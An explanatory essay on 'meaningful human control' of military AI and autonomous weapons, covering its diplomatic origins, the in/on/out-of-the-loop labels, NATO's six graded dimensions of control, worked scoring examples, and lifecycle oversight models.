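# Human-machine teaming in defence: how systems engineers treat meaningful human control as a matter of degree

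## What human control of military AI means and where the idea came from

Meaningful human control (MHC) is the requirement that people can influence an AI-based system in an informed and timely way, so that they can answer for what it does. The phrase comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. Military staffs and engineers now use it for a much wider range of technology, including software that only gives advice.

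People disagree about what meaningful human control requires. The common view is that control is either present or absent, depending on whether a person takes part in the system's decisions. Many defence engineers and human-factors researchers (specialists in how people work with equipment) think of control as a matter of degree. A drone operator may have a good deal of control at the start of a flight and very little an hour later, even though the drone's design is the same.

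### From a parliamentary pledge to a diplomatic term

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that weapon systems would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do, replied the next month with *Killer Robots* (2013), which compared the pledge with the government's own military doctrine. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports possible targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought such an attack could be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war. The minister's pledge did not obviously rule this out. Article 36 argued that somebody sets limits for every mission, even that of a fully autonomous weapon, and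 that setting limits is clearly not enough on its own to count as human control.

The organisation therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed its minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Two years later, in a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control is meaningful only if it amounts to more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

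Timing helped the phrase "meaningful human control" (MHC) spread. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, an international coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That November, 117 states that belong to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly harmful arms, agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that many states at that meeting welcomed MHC as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it.

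UNIDIR's researchers noticed that people were already using "meaningful human control" to refer to control over different things. Article 36 had meant control over individual attacks, but others meant control over a weapon system as a whole, or over its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets). People also disagreed about what would count as control. To some it would mean an operator who makes every decision to attack, while others would accept a reliable and predictable design without an operator involved in each attack. UNIDIR did not think this vagueness made the term unusable, since the laws of war contain other terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". That is a fair defence of a diplomatic principle, but it does little to help an engineer decide how many seconds an operator needs.

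The United States has kept its own wording. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, blames such differences for a stalemate over what MHC means in practice. Trabucco also doubts that Article 36's list adds much, because the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather such information, and accountability comes after the attack, too late to change what the weapon does. The second objection seems weaker, because people who expect to answer for an attack have a reason to prepare it more carefully.

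Meanwhile the idea moved beyond weapons. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO argue that almost every AI system in defence raises moral questions. Their example is software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile. It doesn't fire weapons, but its labels may lead someone further down the chain to use force. A surveillance drone can invade the privacy of the people it films, and a planning tool that estimates civilian harm can shape a commander's choice of attack. The researchers call any decision that affects human values a moral decision, and they want people to make all of them. Article 36's test is hard to extend to this wider scope because it applied to an identifiable event, the individual attack, and a planning tool offers no such event.

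### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of control borrow the engineering idea of a loop, in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses again. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the usual definitions for weapons. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction. Engineers call the second arrangement supervisory control.

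The labels caused problems from the start. Human Rights Watch (2013) found that the term "autonomous weapon system" in the Pentagon's directive covered weapons with a human supervisor as well as weapons without one. Although Human Rights Watch did much to spread the vocabulary, it was already considering the quality of supervision, and it counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was on the loop in name but supervised so little as to be effectively out of it.

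Trabucco describes a scenario in which a near-future Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. A diagram of this system would show a human on the loop, with a working link and the ability to refuse. If human control is treated as a yes-or-no question, the operator's presence is enough to count as control, even if nobody could have understood the situation and answered in fifteen seconds.

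Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, use the term nominal human control for such cases, in which a person is formally part of the system but lacks the time, understanding or means to affect what it does. Both work at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research body. They warn that the loop is too simple a picture of the relations between people and machines, partly because it includes only one person. In the drone scenario, two earlier choices affected the outcome more than the operator did: a campaign planner had allowed the aircraft into the area with permission to strike, and developers had fixed what it would do if no answer came.

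The loop labels also tie control to the moment of action. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes a human "before the loop", who gives a machine its instructions hours or days in advance. This is prior control, as opposed to real-time control, which a person exercises while the system is acting. The paper states that meaningful human control is "not a binary concept", since it varies with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines available.

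A strict yes-or-no test also has the drawback of ruling out weapons that few people object to. Ships have long carried anti-missile guns that can fire automatically, and UNIDIR cites the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for control under discussion in May 2014. Either those weapons are unacceptable, or the test overlooks a form of control.

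### The system around the robot

The engineers' alternative uses a few terms from their field. Systems engineering is the discipline of specifying, designing, integrating and testing a whole system across its life, from first need to retirement. Engineers work from requirements, which are testable statements of what a system must do. Human systems integration is the part of the discipline that deals with the tasks, skills, training, workload and safety of the people in a system. A sociotechnical system is people, machines, procedures and organisations considered together as one system.

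A human-machine team is at least one person and one machine working together over time towards a shared objective. Van Diggelen and colleagues worked out an example with Dutch military experts, set in a fictional country with a separatist conflict. After an explosion in a block of flats, one team searches for victims and another covertly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers on foot and five dog-shaped robots. The robots are unarmed and carry cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. They can find their own way around and recognise images.

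Suppose one of the robots reaches the door of an occupied flat. Going in may help prevent a second explosion, but it will intrude on the people who live there. In the TNO researchers' scheme, a soldier makes that choice, while the robot can handle the stairs by itself. Whether the soldier really has the choice depends on the picture from the robot's camera, the radio signal through the concrete, how busy the soldier is with casualties, and whether the mission orders covered occupied homes. It also depends on experience, because people get better at predicting a machine they have worked with. A team that had never trained with these robots would have less control over the same machines.

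For this reason the researchers describe control as an emergent property, one that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and that no part has alone, so nobody can find it by inspecting the robot. Van Diggelen and colleagues contrast this with chemical weapons, where an inspector can look for an illegal substance, and use the difference to argue against a blanket ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control. They would rather restrict autonomy in particular settings, for instance by keeping armed ground robots out of towns. Supporters of a ban can reply that if outsiders cannot easily verify control, a government's assurance that it exists is worth less.

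The TNO researchers reserve moral decisions for people and give the machine the remaining work. They do not mean that the machine shares the responsibility, though the word "team" may suggest it. The vocabulary has since reached command staffs. *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), from NATO's centre of excellence for command and control (C2COE), treats teaming as a "socio-technical capability" that depends on culture, trust, training and how well staff understand their systems.

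### Why forces want machines that nobody steers

The argument about MHC concerns machines that act for a time without a person steering them. Remote-controlled drones raise moral problems of their own, but they did not start this argument, because a person decides each release of a weapon. Armed forces have practical reasons for wanting machines that can act alone, and the 2023 work lists several. A radio link may fail indoors, in a tunnel or under water, or the enemy may jam it. Events may move too fast for a person, as in cyber operations or defence against hypersonic missiles. A swarm may contain more robots than a force has operators. Van Diggelen and colleagues add in their 2025 paper that an operation may need radio silence to escape detection. Boardman and McNeish add that the system or its information may be too complex for a person to process.

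These reasons affect control differently. When the radio link fails or is deliberately turned off, nobody can supervise, and everyone involved knows it. Any control must come from the orders and limits that people set beforehand. Speed and numbers are more dangerous because they can hide a loss of control. The link works, the operator has a screen and an override button, and the diagram still shows a person on the loop, even if that person can no longer keep up with the machine.

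Some military writers think that meaningful human control (MHC) suits autonomous machines badly. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a chapter on how soldiers work with robots, argues that MHC assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. It proposes replacing MHC with meaningful human command, based on mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. The criticism fits Article 36's demand for a positive human action in every attack, but it fits the engineers' version of MHC less well because they accept decisions that people make in advance as a form of control.

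### Legal duty and military use

Michael Boardman and a colleague, Butcher, distinguished two aims behind the demand for control, and Boardman's later work with McNeish keeps the distinction. Control that is "meaningful" in the narrow sense lets a force meet its legal and ethical obligations. "Effective" control makes the system perform well and serves the military purpose. Boardman and Butcher cover both aims by defining human control as people's ability to make timely and informed choices that influence AI-based systems, and so reach the best possible operational outcome.

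Often one measure serves both aims. A commander who cannot predict where a search robot will go can neither keep it out of private homes nor rely on it to find the injured. The aims conflict over speed. Trabucco grants that a rule requiring a person to authorise each attack would secure meaningful control, but objects that the force would lose the advantage that leads it to buy an autonomous weapon.

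The importance of the first aim depends partly on whether the law requires human control at all. Trabucco says the law does not explicitly require it, but does require any weapon or method of warfare to comply with existing rules. Article 36 conceded in 2013 that no rule explicitly required control over individual attacks, and wanted a treaty for that reason. But it maintained that the existing rules assume a human will make the necessary judgments. Commanders must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect, and no formula determines when harm becomes excessive. The dispute matters to designers because they may trade some effectiveness for speed or lower cost, but they cannot make such trade-offs with a legal duty.

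### The NATO groups

Much of the engineering work comes from groups under the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization. An exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, tried to clarify the term by describing human control along six dimensions, each a matter of degree. A workshop, HFM-322, widened the discussion, and a research task group, HFM-330, worked for four years on how to design and test for control. The task group also adopted a new working description, in which people can make informed choices in sufficient time to bring about a desired effect or to prevent an undesired one, immediately or in the future. This added prevention to Boardman and Butcher's earlier description, which had referred to the best operational outcome.

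The members came from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Sweden and Australia. Boardman and van Diggelen both belonged to HFM-330 and had worked out a common vocabulary as colleagues, which partly explains why the British and Dutch papers agree closely.

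## Six ways in which human control comes in degrees

Boardman and McNeish pair HFM-330's working description of control, which requires "informed choices in sufficient time", with the six dimensions from the earlier exploratory team. A person can meet the description's conditions well, partly or badly, and it does not specify what position the person must have in relation to the machine.

A person's presence does not prove that a system is under meaningful human control, though many people reason as if it did. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, describes the view that a system is not under such control if no person takes part in its decisions or at least oversees them. That sounds reasonable as a minimum, but it does not mean that having a person present is enough. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats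 in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote that it is not enough to press a fire button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness". Most military uses of AI fall between a machine that nobody controls and an operator who understands everything, so a yes-or-no test groups very different systems together.

### The six dimensions

Freedom of choice is the degree to which a user can pick from all possible courses of action. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a US colonel's account of a typical situation in Afghanistan, where Taliban fighters shoot at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. If planning software listed all three options for their commander, the commander would have much more freedom than if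 it offered only a strike with a choice of two munitions, even though the commander would make the decision in both cases.

The ability to affect the system's behaviour depends on the functions designers give the user for changing what the machine does as it operates or limiting it in advance. Automatic anti-missile guns on ships give their crews a fair amount of influence. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, explains that operators set the range of speeds and angles of approach that define a target, and that they can physically disable the gun. However, the gun will also destroy a friendly target that fits the profile. A weapon with only a stop switch gives its crew less influence, and a missile without a radio link gives them none after launch. Safety researchers at the University of York describe a similar gradation for autonomous vehicles and ships: people are in control "but progressively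 less directly" as they go from operating the machine to overriding it, and then to relying on an automated off switch.

Control depends on how much time a person has to take in information, decide and act. Designers who count only the time it takes to press a button will underestimate how much a person needs. The operator in Trabucco's drone scenario had fifteen seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, published a scenario in which a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. Even that may be too short if the commander has to check where the target information came from, a concern that Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported from a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

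A person also needs to understand the situation accurately enough to make an informed choice. The soldiers in the colonel's account did not know whether anyone was living in the building. Video of its entrance from that morning would have helped them, and video from the last ten minutes would have helped more.

Understanding the system means knowing its current state, the source and quality of its information, and the reasons behind its recommendations. An operator can know the ground well and still understand the system poorly. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) repeats a well-known story about a neural network that seemed to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones very accurately, until people noticed that it was relying on whether the sky was overcast or sunny. An officer who had seen only the accuracy figures would have understood something about the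 network, but not enough to know to stop using it when the weather changed.

The last dimension is the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances and how its surroundings will affect it. Kwik compares this with gunnery, where an officer who cannot allow for the wind is a bad commander. With AI, the operator must also foresee what the enemy will do to the machine, such as interfere with it or try to take it over. A soldier may predict a search robot's behaviour almost perfectly in an empty training house but rather poorly in a smoke-filled block of flats.

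The list may not be complete. Bode (2026), of the University of Southern Denmark, told a UN meeting in Geneva that human agency is an under-recognised dimension of human judgment and control. The six dimensions cover part of agency under freedom of choice, but they are less informative about whether a tired junior officer feels able to reject a recommendation that everyone else in the room has accepted.

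### One drone, two flights

The following example and its scores are invented. A force sends the same surveillance drone on two flights, and an analyst rates the operator's control on each dimension from 0 (none) to 4 (full).

| Dimension | Flown by hand over a crowded town | On a preset route over open sea |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | 4 | 2 |
| Ability to affect behaviour | 4 | 1 |
| Time | 1 | 4 |
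| Understanding of the situation | 2 | 4 |
| Understanding of the system | 4 | 4 |
| Ability to predict | 3 | 4 |
| **Plain sum** | **18** | **19** |

Over the town, the pilot can fly the drone anywhere and it responds at once. But obstacles appear with only a second or two of warning, and the pilot sees the crowd only through a camera. Over the sea, planners chose the route before launch, and the operator can do little except call the drone home. But the planners had plenty of time to choose the route, the water is empty, and the drone will almost certainly do what they expect.

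Neither flight dominates the other, because each scores higher on at least one dimension. With all dimensions weighted equally, the sea flight leads by one point. An analyst who cares more about choosing and steering might count freedom of choice and ability to affect behaviour twice, and then the town flight wins by 26 to 22. Any weight above 1.2 on those two dimensions reverses the order. The dimensions don't determine the weight, so the ranking depends on whoever picks it.

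A worse fault of adding up the scores is that a flight can come out ahead even if the operator has no time to act and so cannot use any of its other advantages. A flight with 0 for time and full marks on everything else would total 20, more than either real contender, or 28 with the double weights.

A weakest-link rule avoids this by taking the lowest score as the overall score. The flight with no time correctly gets 0. The town and sea flights both get 1, so the rule cannot rank them, but an engineer can still see what to fix in each. The operator needs more time over the town, which could perhaps come from flying higher or adding a second operator. Over the sea, the operator needs more ability to affect behaviour, perhaps through a link for changing the route.

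The drawback of this rule is that strength on one dimension never makes up for weakness on another. Limited steering matters little over empty water if the planners understood the route, but the rule rates the sea flight no better than a flight with 1 on all six dimensions. It also assumes that a 1 for time is as bad as a 1 for steering, which is again a judgment. Boardman and McNeish give no rule for combining the dimensions and expect projects to test each requirement separately, often with users in live or simulated trials. A profile of six results is more useful to a designer than any total.

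### Why a person's presence proves little

The flight that leaves the operator no time is a case of nominal human control. Boardman and McNeish trace recent interest in this term to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, where delegates used it for the risk that a force includes people mainly to satisfy a policy. A force may also include people as a "moral crumple zone", Elish's 2019 term for a person who takes the blame for a fault in the system, much as the front of a car takes the impact of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver was never really in control, because the designers had provided neither the time nor the awareness needed to step in.

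Lack of time is only one route to nominal control. Kwik collects three others from the literature: supervisors may not understand the system, may know too little about its surroundings, or may trust it too much. The last of these is automation bias, which an organisational chart will not show. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP (2024)) told the UN expert group that research shows people increasingly tend to defer to machines. Küsters argues in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that human control is already an illusion in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, where people formally take part in decisions, because of time pressure, automation bias, opaque systems and inexperience. That is a think tank's broad judgment about three very different wars. It would be more useful with scores like those above, because hurried staff need a different remedy from staff who trust the machine too much.

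In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch, because he believed, correctly, that the alarm was false. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the case as the comforting picture people have in mind when they call for a human in the loop, and warns against relying on it. Petrov helped because he doubted the machine and acted on his doubt. A more trusting officer would have had the same formal role but might have passed on the false alarm.

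### The case for a line

The strongest objection to treating human control as a matter of degree is that law, accountability and a ban require a threshold. A ban must identify the weapons it covers. A court cannot convict a commander of having had 60 per cent of the desirable control. And because almost every system has some human control, a ministry that wants to field a badly supervised weapon can always point to that control and describe what is missing as a matter for improvement.

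Human Rights Watch (2025) told the UN expert group that it had consistently called for meaningful human control over the use of force. By then the group's chair was using a related phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the required amount of control vary with the situation. A draft text from July 2024 covered weapons that need only nominal human input after activation. Article 36 supported this in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith readings, and insisted that any weapon or practice without meaningful human control "must not be permitted". GCSP had earlier warned that without clearer specifications states might resort to nominal control.

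Soldiers need a clear threshold for adequate human control as much as campaigners do. In The Cove's scenario, the commander authorises the strike, the estimate of civilian harm proves right, and the commander thinks about it for six months afterwards. Nobody had set a standard for those ninety seconds, so the commander invented a process, which happened to be a good one. People who will have to answer for a decision deserve to know in advance how much information and time is enough, and they can't learn that from a statement that control "comes in degrees".

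The usual reply, that lawmakers can set a threshold on something that varies by degree, defeats the objection. The law limits alcohol in a driver's blood, for example, even though the amount varies continuously. British defence policy, as Boardman and McNeish quote it, already combines degrees of control with a minimum. The level of control will vary with context and capability, and Britain opposes systems that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement.

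The reply is hard to carry out because blood alcohol is one number, while control has at least six dimensions. A legal minimum for control therefore needs either agreed weights or a floor on each dimension. Floors look better because they stop a force from giving the operator less time in exchange for a sharper camera, but somebody has to set them. When HFM-330 drafted sample requirements from its dimensions, it left the amounts in square brackets, as in "[sufficient time]", for each project to fill in. This is reasonable because a mine-clearing robot and an air-defence battery need different numbers, but it means that the engineers have not yet supplied the thresholds.

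Schraagen reports a partial way round this from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who would use existing targeting rules to set a minimum for what counts as meaningful human control. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, and control that is too weak for them to do so is not meaningful. This bases the minimum on duties that states have already accepted, though deciding how much control is enough then depends on how much those duties require.

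A clear line can also be in the wrong place, as China's position shows. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a Chinese working paper of 2022 would prohibit a weapon only if it meets all five of these conditions: it is lethal, is fully autonomous with no possibility of intervention, cannot be terminated, has indiscriminate effects, and evolves in uncontrolled ways. A lethal, indiscriminate weapon that nobody could stop would escape the prohibition as long as it did not evolve, and China would then ask only for "appropriate" human involvement. This is the reverse of a weakest-link rule, since a weapon has to fail on every count before the ban applies, and so the ban excludes almost nothing.

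Minimum requirements for human control can also be too strict. Crootof warns that more civilians might die if a demand for full awareness of the target area and a quick way to abort any attack ruled out precision-guided munitions.

The UN expert group's provisional *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) instead characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system by whether it can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. That is a reasonable way to decide which weapons the rules should cover, but it cannot settle how much control the people who use them must have, and a treaty will need to do both. The objection therefore does not defeat the graded view, but supporters of that view need to set minimum levels of control before a system goes into use. Otherwise, critics are right to suspect that forces will use "degrees" to excuse whatever control they happen to have.

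### Kwik's chain of control

Kwik, of the University of Amsterdam's law faculty, tried to turn the competing definitions into something a commander could follow. Kwik gathered statements on meaningful human control from states, campaigners, international bodies and academics between 2013 and 2021, gave each equal weight, and sorted their demands into five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Kwik then arranged the elements in causal order around the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon.

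The deployer first learns about the weapon, its surroundings and how each will affect the other. The deployer then chooses the means for a given target, which is called weaponeering. Kwik regards this as the most powerful form of control over any weapon, because the deployer can decide not to use it. A deployer who goes ahead can control the context more tightly, for instance by restricting targets, area and active time, keeping civilians out, or setting the weapon to fire only after it is shot at. Awareness and context control together make the weapon's behaviour predictable. If all these conditions are met, the deployer is accountable, having known what might happen and caused it.

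If, as Kwik's order implies, prediction results largely from understanding the system and the situation, then the drone scores count that understanding twice by adding up all six dimensions. Unlike a weakest-link rule, Kwik's account lets a commander who barely understands a weapon compensate with much tighter limits on where and when it operates. But in earlier work with Van Engers, Kwik argued that a system may be so opaque that it cannot be used lawfully. Allowing trade-offs only above a minimum standard seems closer to how officers handle risk than either simple addition or a weakest-link rule.

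Kwik bases accountability on what the deployer knew, but a deployer who made up for poor understanding with tight limits may not have foreseen the failure that occurred. That basis is therefore weak in just the cases where people will want someone held responsible, although a court might still find it reckless to deploy a machine one does not understand. Kwik also leaves open whether a live link to the weapon is necessary, a question on which experts disagree. The framework gives the commander a sequence of checks but does not yet specify how much transparency or intelligence the law requires.

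### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen starts with what makes a machine autonomous. The human-factors researcher David Kaber had defined an autonomous agent as one that can survive in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. Kaber recognises no levels of autonomy, so a system that lacks any of these abilities is merely automated. Schraagen thinks no existing weapon would meet this definition, and adapts an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that human rationality is "bounded" because people can only reason within simplified models of the world. Weapons likewise act by themselves only within a simplified model and within limits that people have set.

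Schraagen calls the machine's capacity to select and engage targets "platform autonomy" and the decisions about what it should do, and under which constraints, "mission autonomy". The second name is slightly confusing, because people make those decisions. All current weapons have some of each. A guided missile usually goes after one target that people have chosen, while a loitering munition, which circles over an area searching for a certain class of target, has more freedom to choose what it attacks. Schraagen sees no sharp boundary between the two and would rather discuss how people set the limits than which weapons count as "autonomous".

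Schraagen grades how much room the machine has, whereas the NATO exploratory team graded what the person can know and do. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a munition with a small search area and a short flight time is tightly bounded, but its user has poor control if nobody knows that refugees have moved into the area. Kwik fills this gap by insisting that awareness comes before limits.

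Eggert, another contributor to the same volume, objects that control before activation does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary. People may program a weapon to attack enemy fighters, but the machine later selects the individuals, and it may be unclear why it selected one person over another. Schraagen answers that such a weapon has not been properly tested and that commanders would not trust it. For the Harpy, a munition that dives into enemy radars, Schraagen sees little reason for control after launch unless one distrusts the target criteria or the testing.

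That works reasonably well for radars, which emit a recognisable signal. As a general answer, it relies heavily on tests, and Schraagen concedes later in the same chapter that test conditions often don't represent conditions of use and that surprise is always present. If so, some weapons will pass their tests and then encounter a situation outside the limits anyone set. Schraagen shows how people can control a machine that acts alone, but not that they control it enough in any given case.

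### Carrying out a moral decision and making one

Van Diggelen and colleagues' 2023 chapter treats control as varying with context and time, but its rule that only people may make moral decisions is absolute. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made. The difference between carrying out a decision and making one is also a matter of degree, so the rule faces the threshold problem too.

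The researchers give three naval examples. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision, because someone chose its target before launch. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises a ship's sound signature, so its users have described the target less precisely. An unmanned vessel attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The researchers admit they cannot clearly define the boundary along this spectrum, and that experts must judge whether a machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders. In the 2025 paper on team design patterns, van Diggelen and colleagues accept a similar continuum between giving a machine an action to perform and giving it a goal to reach.

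The 2023 rule is compatible with this if "no moral decisions" means "no more than a certain freedom to interpret", but then somebody has to decide how much freedom to allow, just as somebody has to fill in HFM-330's brackets. Read literally, the rule is stricter than the examples suggest, because the chapter rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and a mine that recognises one ship and ignores another plainly does that. Two competent experts could agree on every technical detail of the unmanned vessel and still disagree about whether it is obeying an order or interpreting one.

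## How control is spread over time and over many people

In van Diggelen and colleagues' naval examples, a human decision also has to remain valid for different lengths of time. A torpedo reaches its target within minutes of launch, while a mine may wait for weeks. The people who send out an unmanned vessel may be asleep when it finds a target.

### Deciding early and deciding late

Most missions combine prior control, before the machine acts, with real-time control, while it is acting. Different people usually exercise the two. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a commander planning the mission, an officer briefing the team and soldiers carrying it out, with each of them making an earlier instruction more precise or changing it as new information comes in.

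To exercise prior control, planners have to imagine the situations a machine could meet, including those in which something goes wrong. They decide what it should do in each and turn those decisions into limits it can follow. Boardman and McNeish mention limits on time, area and behaviour, preset responses to particular situations, and criteria for aborting the mission or disabling the machine. Once the machine leaves with these limits loaded, the quality of control depends on how much the planners foresaw. Boardman and McNeish therefore say that meaningful control of this kind requires planners to allow for moral, ethical and legal contingencies. For example, planners who did not consider that a search robot might find a child alone in a flat will not have decided what it should do.

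Real-time control also takes several steps. The sensors have to detect the problem, and the link has to carry that information to the operator. The operator has to work out what is happening and choose a response, and the command has to reach the machine in time to make a difference. Each step takes time, and if any one of them fails, the operator loses control.

People who decide early have time to think but must rely on old information, and waiting for current facts leaves them little time. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments, and they base some of their team design patterns on this idea. The advice is sensible, but it makes the late decisions harder than they look, because an operator needs to know why the planners chose a plan to adjust it well, and the camera picture doesn't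 show their reasons.

### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

A simple calculation shows roughly how quickly early decisions lose their basis. Suppose events that would make a briefing wrong, such as a family returning to an empty house, happen at an average rate of r per hour. If we divide t hours into n short intervals, the chance of no such event in a given interval is about 1 − rt/n, and the chance of none in the whole period is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), the probability that the briefing still holds after t hours.

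| Rate of change | Still holds after 2 hours | Still holds after 24 hours | Time until the chance falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per hour (one change in ten hours) | 82% | 9% | 63 minutes |
| 1 per hour | 14% | almost 0% | 6 minutes |

The rates are invented, and the formula assumes that each rate is constant and that one change doesn't make another more likely. Those assumptions rarely hold in real places. A street may be quiet until the market opens, a single explosion can empty a whole district, and an enemy who learns a machine's limits will change the situation on purpose. The percentages are therefore only illustrative, but the difference between the two rows matters to a planner. An hourly check keeps the briefing fairly reliable in the slower setting but is nearly useless in the faster one.

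Planners can also reduce the rate, r, by limiting the area. If changes are spread evenly over the area, cutting it from ten square kilometres to two reduces r from 0.1 to 0.02 and raises the chance that the briefing holds for a full day from 9% to 62%. This is one reason limits on area are so useful when nobody can supervise the machine.

The formula applies to factual claims, such as "the house is empty". An order not to enter if anyone is inside does not go out of date when the family comes home, because it covers both cases. But planners who write such an order depend on the robot being able to tell whether anyone is there.

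The naval weapons depend to different degrees on people's earlier decisions and on the weapon's own ability to recognise a target. The torpedo depends mainly on the crew having chosen the right ship a few minutes earlier, while the unmanned vessel depends mainly on its ability to recognise a threat. The mine depends on both. It can filter out a ship with the wrong sound, but it cannot detect that the two sides have agreed a ceasefire since it was laid.

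### Control as a property of the whole

Because control is emergent, engineers cannot establish it by testing the parts separately. In an invented example, a robot gives its operator twelve seconds' warning before it acts. The operator needs eight seconds to decide and the radio takes one second to deliver the answer, leaving three seconds to spare. The force gives the same operator a second, identical robot. If both robots send a warning at once, the operator's answer to the second arrives after seventeen seconds, five seconds too late. Testers who checked the robot, the radio and the operator separately would have passed all three.

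Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system adequately and still lose control when several systems operate together, because the combination behaves in ways nobody expected. They want engineers to reassess control whenever a system joins a larger one.

Control also changes after delivery. It grows as operators become familiar with the machine, but an update can suddenly undo some of that learning, and an experienced operator may then predict the new version less accurately than a beginner who has no old habits. Moving the machine to a new country can have a similar effect even if the software stays the same. Boardman and McNeish consider continued feedback particularly important after engineers retrain a model or a force uses the system in a new setting. Design and testing may then have to happen quickly in the field, which they admit will be difficult during an operation.

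If control is an emergent property of the whole system, a supplier could use that as an excuse and say that its own part was fine. But safety is also a property of the whole system, and engineers still set requirements for parts such as brakes and alarms. They can do the same for control, provided that they also test the parts together and someone is answerable for the result.

### Lifecycle models

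If people can gain or lose control at any point in a system's life, engineers need to track where this happens. In 2020 the United Kingdom submitted a diagram to the UN expert group that specialists call the "sunrise" diagram. Its inner layer divides a weapon's life into six stages. The next layer gives examples of "touchpoints" in each stage, which are activities where people can exercise control or enable others to do so. The outer layer adds wider influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram shows that many people are involved, but it doesn't show how much each touchpoint contributes, so a force could have touchpoints at every stage and still give the operator three seconds to decide.

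Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum proposed a grid with three layers and three periods. The examples below are some of those that Boardman and McNeish give.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review of the weapon | Legal advice to commanders | Review of whether the policy worked |
| Sociotechnical | Training and division of tasks | Checks on compliance and records of who is accountable | Analysis of serious incidents |
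| Technical | Testing and review of training data | Limits for the particular mission and monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Use of collected data to retrain the system |

The right-hand column is unusual because it covers the time after an attack, when people can no longer change the outcome. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) explains why the grid concerns "oversight" instead of control. Different fields define control differently, and engineers and soldiers normally mean the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly. Verdiesen argues that people lose this ability once they launch an autonomous weapon. Oversight is broader and includes institutions that make people explain their actions so that others can avoid the same mistake.

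The claim about launch is too general, because some weapons can be aborted after launch and limits set beforehand also prevent outcomes. The right-hand column still belongs, because the analysis of one mission is part of preparing for the next. People can use it to prevent later harm, but only if someone passes the findings back to the designers and planners.

The grid does not show how its cells depend on each other. Umbrello addresses one such dependency by linking control over design with control over operations. Planners decide where, when and against what a force will use a weapon, while designers decide how the weapon responds to its users and whether anyone can understand its behaviour. Boardman and McNeish report that Umbrello considers control over design the stricter of the two, because under it an operator's ability to intervene does not imply that the operator understands why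 the system behaves as it does.

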